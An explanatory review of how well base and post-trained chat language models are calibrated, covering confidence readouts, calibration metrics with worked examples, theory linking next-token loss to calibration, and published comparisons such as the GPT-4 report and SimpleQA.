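# Calibration of base and chat language models on unfamiliar tasks

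## Base models, chat models and what calibrated confidence means

A language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. When the text is a question, those probabilities give a measure of the model's confidence in its answer. The model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, if it puts 70% on its answer to each of a thousand questions, about 700 of those answers should be right. If only 500 are right, the model is overconfident, and someone who relied on the 70% would accept more wrong answers than they expected.

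A base model has learned only to predict the next token of text. A chat model is a base model that has had further training, called post-training, to make it answer questions and follow instructions. Base models are often well calibrated. Several groups, including Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, have found that the chat versions of the same models are less so. It is harder to say whether calibration also worsens on subjects, tasks and answer formats that post-training never targeted. The answer depends on what the post-training consisted of, how researchers get a confidence number from the model, and how they score that number.

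### How a base model becomes a chat model

Pretraining runs over trillions of tokens of text. For a text $x_1, \dots, x_T$ the loss is

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

which falls when the model gives more probability to the token that actually came next. A model with only this training continues text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of the prompt "What is the capital of France?", which a base model may continue with the same question about Germany and then Italy. To get an answer out of a base model, researchers write a prompt in which an answer is the natural continuation, for instance by ending it with "Answer:", and they often put a few solved examples in front (a "few-shot" prompt).

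Instruction tuning comes next. It trains the model on example instructions paired with good responses, using the same next-token loss as pretraining but computing it only on the response tokens. According to Lambert, the standard recipe when ChatGPT appeared used about 10,000 examples, and Tülu 3, a later open recipe, used about a million. This stage also introduces the chat template, the markers that divide a prompt into user and assistant turns. In normal use, a chat model receives every question inside this template.

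Preference optimization starts from pairs of responses to the same prompt $x$, where a judge has chosen one, $y_c$, and rejected the other, $y_r$. In the classic version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model $r$, which gives each response a score, with the loss

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns a difference in scores into a probability that the judge prefers $y_c$. The language model, written $\pi$, then produces its own responses, and training adjusts it to maximize

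$$\mathbb{E}\,[r(x, y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The second term is a penalty on how far the model's distribution has moved from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the model at the start of this stage, and $\beta$ sets its weight. Direct preference optimization (DPO) aims at the same objective without a separate reward model. Its loss is

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right),$$

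so it rewards the model for raising the probability of the chosen response, relative to the starting model, by more than that of the rejected one.

The newest stage is reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check, such as maths answers or code that has to pass tests. The reward is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. A common algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of responses to each question and judges each response by its reward relative to the rest of the group (*WildTrace*, 2026). A correct answer gets a reward of 1 whether the model gave it a probability of 40% or 99%. Lambert notes that many reasoning models also drop the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

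In practice, developers mix and repeat these stages. DeepSeek R1 went through two rounds of reinforcement learning with a round of supervised fine-tuning between them, and several 2026 models were made by training specialist models and then distilling them into one. The term "chat model" therefore covers some very different training histories. Base models can also have instruction data in their training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models whose data and intermediate checkpoints are all public. The base model goes through a "midtraining" phase of 100 billion tokens, in which the developers included instruction data and written-out reasoning to prepare it for post-training. Comparing it with its chat version therefore shows the effect of adding much more instruction data to a model that has already seen some.

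### Five ways to read confidence from a model

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) illustrates its prompts with the question "Who was the first president of the United States?" The examples of all five methods here use the same question, with invented probabilities.

For *option probability*, the prompt lists lettered choices (Barack Obama, George Washington, Michael Jackson) and the experimenter reads the probability of the letter B. The answer is a single token, so its probability is easy to interpret. Kadavath and colleagues stress that the model has to see the options. Otherwise the probability of the same answer is spread over "Washington", "George Washington, the first US president" and all other phrasings.

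*Average token probability* works on a free-text answer $y_1, \dots, y_T$. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BaseCal*, compute it as

$$c = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

If the model writes "George" with probability 0.60 and then "Washington" with probability 0.98, the average is 0.79. The 0.60 may be low only because the reply could also have begun with "The first president was", not because of any uncertainty about the president. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) uses the geometric mean instead, which gives 0.77 here.

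*Sampled-answer confidence* counts differently worded versions of the same answer together. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) draw many responses to the same question, use a second language model to reduce each one to a short answer, and take the share of the most common answer as the confidence. If eight out of ten responses name Washington, the confidence is 0.8.

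*P(True)* uses a second prompt containing the question and a proposed answer, "George Washington". The model judges whether that answer is true or false, and its confidence is the probability it assigns to "True".

*Stated confidence* is a number or phrase that the model writes out. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) prompts the model for a score from 0 ("completely unsure") to 100 ("absolutely certain") and divides it by 100. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also try seven phrases from "very low" to "very high", which they map onto evenly spaced values from 0 to 1. Unlike the other four readouts, stated confidence is generated text, and it need not match the model's underlying probabilities.

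A model can be well calibrated on one of these readouts and poorly calibrated on another. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested the base version of Google's Gemma 3 4B on MMLU, a benchmark of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. The average gap between confidence and accuracy, where 0 is perfect, was 0.06 for option probability, 0.02 for P(True) and 0.46 for stated percentages.

No single readout is always best. Tan and colleagues measured the same kind of gap for a chat model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, on two benchmarks. On MMLU, the model's token probabilities had the smallest gap of three readouts (0.11, against 0.20 for stated confidence and 0.30 for P(True)). On Natural Questions, where the model answers in free text, they had the largest (0.45, against 0.27 for stated confidence and 0.44 for P(True)).

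Even a single readout of confidence changes with the prompt. Kim and Kang held each answer from five chat models on four datasets fixed and changed only the text before it. The answers had a mean token probability of 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced them. Across the 20 combinations of model and dataset, the probability after the bare question was below the model's accuracy in 18, and the probability after the original prompt was above it in all 20. In those 18 combinations, the model would count as underconfident under one prompt and overconfident under the other.

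### How researchers score confidence

The most common measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts $N$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence and compares average confidence with accuracy in each:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|.$$

Take ten answers, seven of them right, and ten bins of equal width. Only three of the bins have anything in them.

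| Bin | Confidence and outcome | Mean confidence | Share right | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9–1.0 | 0.98 right, 0.96 right, 0.94 wrong, 0.92 right | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 0.78 right, 0.76 wrong, 0.74 right, 0.72 wrong | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 0.5–0.6 | 0.56 right, 0.54 right | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.09 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.27.

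The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence $f_i$ and the outcome $o_i$, coded 1 for right and 0 for wrong:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (f_i - o_i)^2.$$

The Brier score for the ten answers is 0.25, the same score that a confidence of 0.5 on every answer would give. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true probability. It depends on both calibration and discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

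AUROC measures discrimination alone. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_R\, n_W}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{right}}\;\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{wrong}} \Big(\mathbf{1}[c_i > c_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[c_i = c_j]\Big),$$

where $n_R$ and $n_W$ count the right and wrong answers. Seven right and three wrong answers make 21 pairs, and the right answer has the higher confidence in 11 of them. That gives 0.52, barely above the 0.5 of pure chance. (A model that reported 0.7 for all ten answers would have an ECE of zero and an AUROC of exactly 0.5, which is a reason to report both.)

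ECE is the number that papers quote most, but it depends on how the answers are binned. With two equal-width bins instead of ten, all ten answers fall into the upper bin, where mean confidence is 0.79 and accuracy is 0.70. The ECE drops from 0.27 to 0.09 because the underconfident answers between 0.5 and 0.6 now cancel part of the overconfidence at higher confidence. The placement of the bins matters as well as their number. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues and Kadavath and colleagues could both accurately describe their measure as "ECE with 10 bins", but the first group uses bins of equal width and the second puts an equal number of answers in each bin. In this example, the second method gives one answer per bin and an ECE of 0.39.

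A sample of ten answers exaggerates the problem. Kim and Kang had roughly 700 to 1,200 questions in each of their settings, and when they swapped one ECE estimator for another, the difference between stated and token confidence changed by 0.027 or less on average. But *Consistent and Asymptotically Unbiased Estimation of Proper Calibration Errors* (2023) points out that no number of bins is the best default, and that fixed bins give a lower bound on the true calibration error. In small samples, chance noise within the bins pushes the estimate up.

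A bigger difference comes from which predictions enter the sum. For multiple-choice questions, Kadavath and colleagues compute ECE over the model's top answer only. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues count all four options, so each question contributes four predictions, three of which should be low. For example, a model might put 0.90 on its top option in each of 100 questions and split the remaining 0.10 evenly over the other three. If the top option is right 70 times and each of the others is right 10 times, the ECE over top answers is 0.20. Over all options, a quarter of the predictions have a gap of 0.20 between confidence and accuracy, and three quarters have a gap of 0.067 (0.033 against 0.10), so the ECE for the same answers is 0.10, half as large.

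Some stricter definitions check calibration separately for each predicted label. Ordinary ECE pools all answers with a confidence of, say, 0.7, whichever label the model chose, so overconfidence on one label can offset underconfidence on another. *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (2021) constructs a predictor with an ordinary ECE of 0 but an error of 0.4 when each predicted label is checked separately. An ECE of 0.05 in one paper and 0.10 in another is therefore weak evidence that the second model is worse calibrated. Comparisons within a paper, where the same team scored base and chat versions the same way, are much stronger evidence.

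Several of the arguments about post-training turn on a simple repair, temperature scaling. A model computes a raw score, or logit, $z_i$ for each option before converting the scores to probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every logit by one number $T$:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

Raising $T$ above 1 flattens the probabilities, and lowering it below 1 sharpens them. At $T = 2.5$, the value Kadavath and colleagues applied to an RLHF model, a probability of 0.98 on one of two options becomes 0.83. The order of the options stays the same, so the model's choice and its accuracy do not change. Fitting $T$ normally requires a set of questions with known answers, so the choice of questions matters.

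### What "out-of-domain" can mean

A test is out-of-domain when it differs from some set of training data, and papers disagree about which set they mean. It could be the post-training data, but post-training can have several stages that use different data. Lambert reports that Tülu 3 used only maths prompts for reinforcement learning, so a history question is outside that stage's data, though quite possibly among the topics covered by the million examples in the earlier instruction-tuning stage.

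The other candidate is the data that researchers used to fit a confidence method. Kadavath and colleagues trained a model to predict P(IK), the probability that it will answer a question correctly, before it produces an answer. They trained this predictor on trivia and tested it on arithmetic, code and story completion. Its AUROC was 0.86 on trivia and 0.61 on story completion. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also tests a fine-tuning method for confidence outside its training domain. With confidence averaged over several samples, the method cut ECE from 0.18 to 0.10 on data like its training data and from 0.31 to 0.18 on other data. The proportional improvement was similar, but the fine-tuned model was still about as miscalibrated out of domain as the original model had been in domain.

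Training and test can differ in subject (law to chemistry), task (trivia to programming) or answer format (a letter to a sentence), and one can change without the others. For example, posing MMLU questions without their options changes the format but keeps the subject. Even a change of prompt may be enough to undo a calibration fix. Kim and Kang found that a calibration map fitted under one prompt did not carry over to another, even though the questions and answers were identical. A paper that reports good results "out of distribution" after moving from one set of multiple-choice questions to another has tested only one of these shifts.

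For most models, nobody outside the developer can check whether a test was out-of-domain with respect to the training. Lambert observes that the developers of the most complex models have not released full details of their training. Developers of models with downloadable weights often disclose little more. Ettinger and colleagues note that all the leading open work on reinforcement learning with checkable answers had built on models whose pretraining and midtraining data were undisclosed, so the benchmark questions may already have been in that data. If so, a model can look well calibrated on a supposedly new task because it was trained on its questions. MMLU is a likely case, since it dates from 2021 and its questions are public. A developer can also include training exercises written in the style of a benchmark, which a search for copied questions would not find.

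Researchers can partly get around this. With fully open models such as Olmo 3, they can search the training text for test questions and measure calibration after each training stage. When they fit a temperature or a P(IK) predictor themselves, they know exactly which questions they used, so they can show that the correction carries over to other questions. That is a more modest claim than saying a chat model stays calibrated on tasks its post-training never covered, and it has much better support.

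## Why pretraining yields calibrated answers, and on which tasks

Any calibration a base model has must come from the next-token loss, because nobody trains the model to report how sure it is of an answer. The explanation is simple for single tokens. A recent theory extends it to whole answers, which a model can word in many ways. The theory is partly proved and partly conjectured, and has a good deal of experimental support.

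### Why log loss rewards accurate probabilities

Suppose that a certain kind of context comes up many times in the training text, and that the same token follows it 60% of the time. If the model gives that token a probability of $q$, and we lump all the other tokens together, its average loss is

$$-0.6 \log q - 0.4 \log(1-q).$$

With natural logarithms, the expected log loss for an event with probability 0.6 is 0.696 at $q = 0.7$ and 0.673, the minimum, at $q = 0.6$. Log loss is therefore a proper scoring rule, like the Brier score.

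Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, write out the general case. Let $p_x$ be the true distribution of the next token after context $x$, and $q_x$ the model's distribution. Then

$$L = \mathbb{E}_x\, H(p_x) + \mathbb{E}_x\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_x \,\|\, q_x).$$

The first term is the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can remove. The second is zero only if the model's probabilities are exactly right. Part of it is calibration error, which the model could remove by relabelling its probabilities, for example by assigning 60% wherever it now assigns 70%. The rest is information in the context that the model fails to use. A model that ignored the context and always gave each token a probability equal to its overall frequency in the language would be perfectly calibrated but nearly useless. Calibration error is the easier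 part to remove, since doing so takes no new knowledge about the text.

If pretraining removes miscalibration, relabelling a base model's probabilities afterwards should barely reduce its loss. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested this on 45 base models, from 7 million to 72 billion parameters, using 96 texts from an August 2026 web crawl to limit overlap with the training data. They fitted a two-parameter correction to the top token's probability on half of the texts and scored it on the other half. The largest gain was 0.044% of the model's loss, and for one model the correction made the loss slightly worse. More flexible corrections, which could change the probability of every token, gained less than 0.34%. The test rules out any large error that a simple relabelling would fix, but it cannot prove that the models are calibrated, because a better correction might still fix an error that these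 missed.

Training minimizes the loss on text the model has seen, but calibration depends on the loss on new text. In *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (2023), Błasiok, Gopalan, Hu and Nakkiran proved that a predictor is close to calibrated exactly when no simple post-processing of its output would lower its test loss by much. They point out that earlier image classifiers fitted small training sets perfectly, so their low training loss did not imply a low test loss. Language models train on so much text that the two losses are nearly the same. Nakkiran and colleagues add that developers of language models watch the test loss and stop training before it starts to rise, whereas developers of image classifiers care about the error rate and often continue training past that point.

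The argument applies to predicting the next token after real text, and much less to long passages that the model writes itself. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) studies whether the entropy of a model's generated text matches its log loss on human text. The known ways to correct a mismatch all raise log loss. A correction that doesn't raise it is possible in theory, but it involves predicting the entropy of the remaining text at every step and is impractical.

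### From tokens to meanings

The argument applies directly to multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single token. It is harder to apply to open-ended questions, because the next-token loss does not account for the fact that "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" all express the same answer.

Nakkiran and colleagues start with a function $B$ that sorts all possible responses to a question into groups. The model's probability for group $k$ is the total probability of the responses in it:

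$$\pi_x(k) = \sum_{z\,:\,B_x(z)=k} p(z \mid x).$$

The group of responses with the highest probability is the model's answer, and that probability is its confidence. Sampled-answer confidence estimates this probability. The theory works for any way of grouping responses, but the interesting case is grouping by meaning.

Now suppose that a model is overconfident in the following way. On the questions where its top group has a probability of 70%, the top group is right only 60% of the time. There is then an easy way to lower the loss. On each of these questions, multiply the probability of every response in the top group by 6/7, and of every other response by 4/3. The top group falls from 0.7 to 0.6, the rest rises from 0.3 to 0.4, and the average loss per question falls by

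$$0.6 \log\frac{0.6}{0.7} + 0.4 \log\frac{0.4}{0.3} \approx 0.023.$$

The model can make this change without knowing which answers are wrong, because it only has to lower its confidence wherever that confidence is 70%. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that a model should learn such an easy improvement during pretraining.

Their argument starts with a theorem about rules that scale the top group's probability up or down by an amount that depends only on the confidence. A model is perfectly calibrated on a set of questions if and only if no such rule would lower its loss on those questions. The example shows why such a rule can always improve a miscalibrated model. The reverse holds because the loss is convex in the strength of the adjustment, so if a slight adjustment in either direction does not help, a larger one will not help either. The theorem holds regardless of how the model was trained.

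They also prove an approximate version. For log loss, it implies that an average gap of $g$ between confidence and accuracy adds at least $2g^2$ to the loss per answer, or 0.02 for a gap of ten percentage points. Smaller gaps add much less: giving 70% confidence to answers that are right 68% of the time adds only about 0.001, so removing the last couple of points barely lowers the pretraining loss.

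The second step is the conjecture that pretraining finds every loss-reducing adjustment that is easy for the model to learn. This is a fairly weak assumption, since the model can still be far from the best possible one. A related theorem (Nakkiran et al., 2024) states roughly that if small networks can compute a set of adjustments, and we take the network with the lowest loss among somewhat larger ones, none of those adjustments would reduce its loss further. Real training does not find the exact minimum, so the theorem supports the conjecture without proving it.

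The third step asks when the adjustment is easy to learn. A model writes one token at a time, so it cannot simply scale a whole group of responses. It has to get the same effect by changing the probability of each token. Let $v$ be the model's confidence before it starts writing, and $g_i$ the probability that the finished response will land in the top group, given the tokens up to and including $z_i$. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that the adjusted probability of the token is proportional to

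$$p(z_i \mid x, z_{<i})\,\big[\,1 + (e^{\tau(v)} - 1)\,g_i\,\big],$$

where $\tau(v)$ sets how far the rule moves the confidence. Going from 70% to 60% means $e^{\tau} \approx 0.64$. Suppose that "Paris" is the top group, and that the response can begin with "Paris", "Rome" or "The". Beginning with "Paris" settles the matter, so $g_i = 1$. Beginning with "Rome" gives $g_i = 0$, and beginning with "The" leaves it at 0.7. After rescaling, the probability of "Paris" is multiplied by 0.86 and that of "Rome" by 1.33, while "The" stays where it was. If the model does begin with "The", the correction happens later, when it names the city.

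The model can use the formula only if it can work out $v$ and $g_i$. This requires predicting, starting before the first token, which group its own response will fall into, but not identifying which group is correct. The prediction is easy for "What is the capital of France?" but usually not for a problem that takes a page of working, which is why Nakkiran and colleagues expect written-out reasoning to break calibration.

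They prove that a small circuit could compute the adjustment, given these probabilities, but not that training would find it. The overall claim is therefore a conjecture with one step fully proved. It says that a base model will be calibrated if it can easily learn to predict its own distribution of answers from the question alone. The claim also covers only the confidence in the top answer. Calibrating the probabilities of all the groups at once would require far more adjustments than a model could learn.

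### The assumption about test questions

The theorem links calibration on a set of questions to loss on the same set. But pretraining minimizes loss over the whole training corpus, and school maths problems are a tiny part of it. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore assume that a base model has no easy improvement left on any single test set. They consider this plausible when the test set resembles a reasonably large part of the pretraining data.

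They sketch a more formal version, in which the model must also be able to tell the different kinds of question apart. If it can't, it may be overconfident on trivia and underconfident on maths, and no single correction applied to both would lower the loss. Their datasets are easy to tell apart, and probably easier still because each prompt begins with five solved questions from the dataset in use.

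This assumption matters for unfamiliar tasks. If a type of question is rare in the training text, miscalibration on it adds little to the training loss, so the theory gives no reason to expect calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues give the example of TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common human misconceptions. It does not fit their assumption, so a base model that was miscalibrated on it would not be evidence against their theory. This is fair, but it makes the theory harder to refute, since outsiders usually cannot check how much of the pretraining data resembled a given test.

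### Base models on open questions

The theory predicts that base models should be calibrated on ordinary questions when they answer straight away, whether in a word or in a sentence. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this on four datasets. TriviaQA contains trivia questions, and SimpleQA contains factual questions chosen because they were hard for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. GSM8K contains grade-school word problems, and OpenMathInstruct-2 contains mostly competition-level maths problems. The models came from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families and had between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters.

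The team used up to 10,000 questions per dataset. For each question, they put five solved examples in the prompt and drew 50 responses at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. The examples showed the model whether to answer with a word or short phrase, or with a complete sentence. The team varied the wording of the example sentences so that the model would phrase the same answer in different ways. For maths answers in the short style, a program extracted the final number. Qwen3 14B, a chat model, grouped all other responses by meaning.

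They scored the results with SmoothECE, a version of ECE that replaces the bins with a weighted average over nearby confidences. They fixed the smoothing width at 0.05, so the scores are roughly comparable to ordinary ECE with bins of that width.

Nearly all of the base models were well calibrated in both styles and on all four datasets. On OpenMathInstruct-2, for instance, the Qwen3 base models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters had errors between 0.017 and 0.031. Writing a full sentence made little difference, which is what the theory predicts if calibration depends on the meaning of the answer rather than on its phrasing. (Many of the chat models were miscalibrated on the same questions.)

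Calibration error also had no visible relation to accuracy. A model that is rarely right can still be calibrated if its sampled answers vary enough. When the most common of 50 answers comes up only five times, the model's confidence is 0.1, and it is calibrated if it is right on a tenth of such questions. A base model's answers will often vary this much when it has to answer a competition problem without any working.

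These results are strong evidence that base models are calibrated across quite different subjects and levels of difficulty, but they don't show whether the models are calibrated on tasks missing from the pretraining data. Trivia and school maths are common on the web, and TriviaQA and GSM8K were public before developers trained any of these models.

Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the proposed mechanism more directly. If calibration depends on whether a model can predict its own answers, then measuring how well it can do so should show which settings are calibrated. For each of five Qwen2.5 base models, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, they trained a rank-8 LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a model whose original weights stay fixed. They trained the adapter to answer GSM8K questions immediately, giving the same short answers as the original model in the same proportions.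 The training data were 50 responses from the original model to each question, so the adapter learned to copy the model's mistakes too. The team then measured how far the adapter's answer distribution was from the original model's on 2,000 held-out questions.

The adapter test covered short answers, full sentences and written-out reasoning, in 15 combinations of model and response style. Calibration error was low where the adapter could match the model closely. The adapter matched poorly for the reasoning responses and for the smallest model's full-sentence answers, and both were badly calibrated. Under the general rule that base models are calibrated when they answer directly, those full-sentence answers should have been well calibrated, but the adapter test correctly identified them as an exception.

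The evidence still comes from only one family of models and one dataset, and the reasoning responses account for most of the high errors. But the test doesn't require knowing the correct answers, so a researcher could run it on a new task's questions alone to get some idea of whether a base model's confidence is likely to be reliable. Nobody has yet shown that it works on tasks far from the pretraining data, where it would be most useful.

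### Earlier results on multiple choice

The best-known evidence that base models are calibrated comes from Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, who in 2022 tested four base models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters. The models had the same architecture, and each was trained on 850 billion tokens. The team measured the probability each model gave to each answer option on all the multiple-choice tasks in BIG-bench, a large and varied collection of tests, and on MMLU, TruthfulQA, QuALITY (questions about long passages) and LogiQA (logic problems).

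The largest models were well calibrated on all of these tasks, even LogiQA, which was difficult for the models, and TruthfulQA, where Nakkiran and colleagues' assumption fails. In almost all cases, calibration improved with model size. It also improved when the prompt contained five solved examples instead of none. Listing the possible answers may have helped on TruthfulQA, because a model that would repeat a popular misconception when answering freely can still assign substantial probability to the correct option.

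Small changes in format hurt calibration more than changes in subject. By default, BIG-bench lists the choices without letters and has the model write out the whole answer, and calibration was worse in this format than with lettered options. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" also hurt calibration. On MMLU, this change lowered accuracy considerably and made the probability assigned to option D a poor guide to how often D was correct. Even the 52-billion-parameter model used "none of the above" too rarely, and giving it 20 solved examples did not help.

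Kadavath and colleagues suggest that the model misuses "none of the above" because choosing it requires ruling out every other option, whereas with ordinary options the model only has to compare the concrete answers. This can't be the whole explanation, because the 52-billion-parameter model was well calibrated, except for overconfidence at the extremes, when asked whether a single proposed answer was true or false. It could evaluate single answers reasonably well but still misused the option that depends on those evaluations. An unfamiliar format can therefore affect a base model's calibration more than an unfamiliar subject does.

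### Why size mattered in only one of the studies

Kadavath and colleagues (2022) found that larger base models were better calibrated, while Nakkiran and colleagues (2025) found that even models with under a billion parameters were calibrated about as well as much larger ones. These results are compatible because the first study measured the probability of an answer's letter, and the second measured how often sampled answers agreed in meaning. Nakkiran and colleagues note this difference and say that other work on multiple-choice questions has also found that calibration improves with size.

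Model size affects calibration when answers are letters but not when they are judged by meaning, likely because the lettered format requires a separate skill. The model has to compare the options and then match its choice to the right letter. A small model may be able to name Washington as the first president but not reliably connect that answer to "B". To answer in its own words, it only has to continue the text in the usual way.

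Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' results on plain text fit this explanation. Their two-parameter correction reduced the loss by only 0.018% even for a Pythia model with 14 million parameters, far smaller than any model in the other two studies. The more flexible corrections helped small models more, reducing the loss by about 0.33% for Pythia 70M and 0.11% for Pythia 12B, but both reductions are tiny. If very small models are this close to calibrated when predicting the next token of ordinary text, the trend in the 2022 study probably comes from the question format rather than from small models being poorly calibrated in general.

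The models also differ in age and training. Some recent base models, like Olmo 3, were trained on instruction data, so a small model from 2025 may have had more training in answering questions than a small model from 2022. The Anthropic models differed only in size, whereas Nakkiran and colleagues compared many families and used accuracy as a stand-in for scale, which could hide a weak trend within one family.

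Accuracy alone doesn't explain the 2022 trend either. Kadavath and colleagues plotted calibration error against accuracy for each BIG-bench task and found no noticeable correlation. To settle the question, a study would need to score one family of base models on the same questions with both lettered options and sampled answers, which neither team did.

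## What developers have reported about calibration before and after RLHF

Anthropic in 2022 and OpenAI in 2023 published the two best-known comparisons of a base model with its chat version, each using its own models. Both found that post-training made calibration worse. Most of what developers have published since then describes only finished models, so it can show whether a chat model is overconfident but not whether post-training caused the overconfidence.

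### Anthropic's temperature experiment

Kadavath and colleagues devoted nearly all of their paper to base models. In "a quick experiment", they also tested chat models that Anthropic had trained from the same base models, using RLHF to make them helpful and harmless. The chat models' raw probabilities were very badly calibrated, but temperature scaling with T = 2.5 fixed most of the problem on all three evaluations the team plotted.

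With two options, this correction lowers a probability of 90% to 71%. If the correction is about right, the RLHF model's answers were correct only about 71% of the time when it gave them a probability of 90%.

The same temperature worked for all three evaluations, which suggests that RLHF had sharpened the model's probabilities by a similar amount on each. If RLHF had inflated confidence much more on one task than on another, no single temperature would have corrected both. Kadavath and colleagues note a similar result in earlier Anthropic work on gender bias, where RLHF models had bias scores very similar to those of a base model run at a lower temperature. They were not surprised, since reinforcement learning tends to concentrate a model's probability on the outputs that earn the most reward.

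This evidence is encouraging but limited to a paragraph and a set of calibration curves, with no ECE values. If the team chose 2.5 using the same three evaluations, the fit will look somewhat better than it would on a fourth, although tuning a single number carries little risk of overfitting.

Kadavath and colleagues also warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature could not correct. A single temperature moves all confidence in the same direction, so it can't correct a model that has become overconfident about law and underconfident about chemistry, or one that now gives its wrong answers as much probability as its right ones. Many current models go through long reinforcement learning on maths and code, often without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, so the 2022 experiment provides little evidence about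 their calibration.

### The GPT-4 calibration plots

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows calibration plots for the pretrained and post-trained models on the same subset of MMLU. OpenAI sorted the probabilities each model gave to the letters A, B, C and D into bins and plotted the accuracy in each bin. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.007 for the pretrained model and 0.074 for the post-trained one. In the text, OpenAI describes the pretrained model as "highly calibrated" and writes that "after the post-training process, the calibration is reduced". In the caption, it writes that post-training "hurts calibration significantly".

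An ECE of 0.074 may understate how overconfident the model was in its top answers, because the plots count all four options of each question. When a model is overconfident in its top answer and underconfident in the other three, counting all four makes the ECE half as large as it would be for top answers alone. If all of the error took this form, and OpenAI computed the ECE from the plotted bins, the top answers were overconfident by about 15 percentage points after post-training and by between one and two points before it. This rough conversion gives a better idea of what a user would notice.

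Post-training probably did not make the model less accurate. OpenAI also gave the base and post-trained versions the multiple-choice questions from a range of professional and academic exams, and they did equally well on average. If the same is true of the MMLU subset, post-training raised the model's confidence without changing how often it was right.

The plots cannot show which part of post-training reduced calibration. OpenAI withheld nearly all details of the training method but mentioned at least three ingredients: RLHF, additional supervised fine-tuning data, and a set of GPT-4 classifiers that gave extra reward for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. OpenAI attributes the reduced calibration to "the post-training process" as a whole, though people often cite the plots as evidence about RLHF.

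They also cover only one benchmark in one format. OpenAI machine-translated MMLU and reported accuracy in 26 languages, which would have been a good way to test calibration on familiar questions in less familiar text. It also compared the base and RLHF models on TruthfulQA, where RLHF greatly improved accuracy. Calibration might even have improved there, because higher accuracy can offset higher confidence. The report doesn't give calibration results for either task, and it doesn't compare the models' calibration using sampled answers or stated confidence.

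The GPT-4 Technical Report also gives no results for the post-trained model at an adjusted temperature. Dividing the model's logits by a constant and redrawing the calibration plot would have shown whether this largely corrects its miscalibration, as Kadavath and colleagues found for their RLHF model.

*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), published the same month, measured the probabilities that GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 gave to answer options on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. Answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, while answers to which GPT-3.5 gave a similar probability were right only 55% of the time. Because this compares two generations of model, it is consistent with GPT-4 being worse calibrated than its own base model.

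### Later reports on finished models

OpenAI published calibration curves again in 2024, when it released SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested four finished models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, and the early reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini.

The team first asked each model for its best guess and a percentage confidence. Answers given with higher confidence were more often correct, but every model's accuracy was well below its stated confidence. The team then asked each question 100 times at temperature 1 and compared the frequency of the most common answer with its accuracy. o1-preview was the best calibrated on this measure, with frequency roughly equal to accuracy. In both tests, the larger model of each pair was better calibrated.

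These curves are hard to interpret, partly because of how OpenAI chose the test questions. The question writers checked each question against four responses from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and kept it only if at least one response was wrong. This filter can make even a perfectly calibrated model look overconfident.

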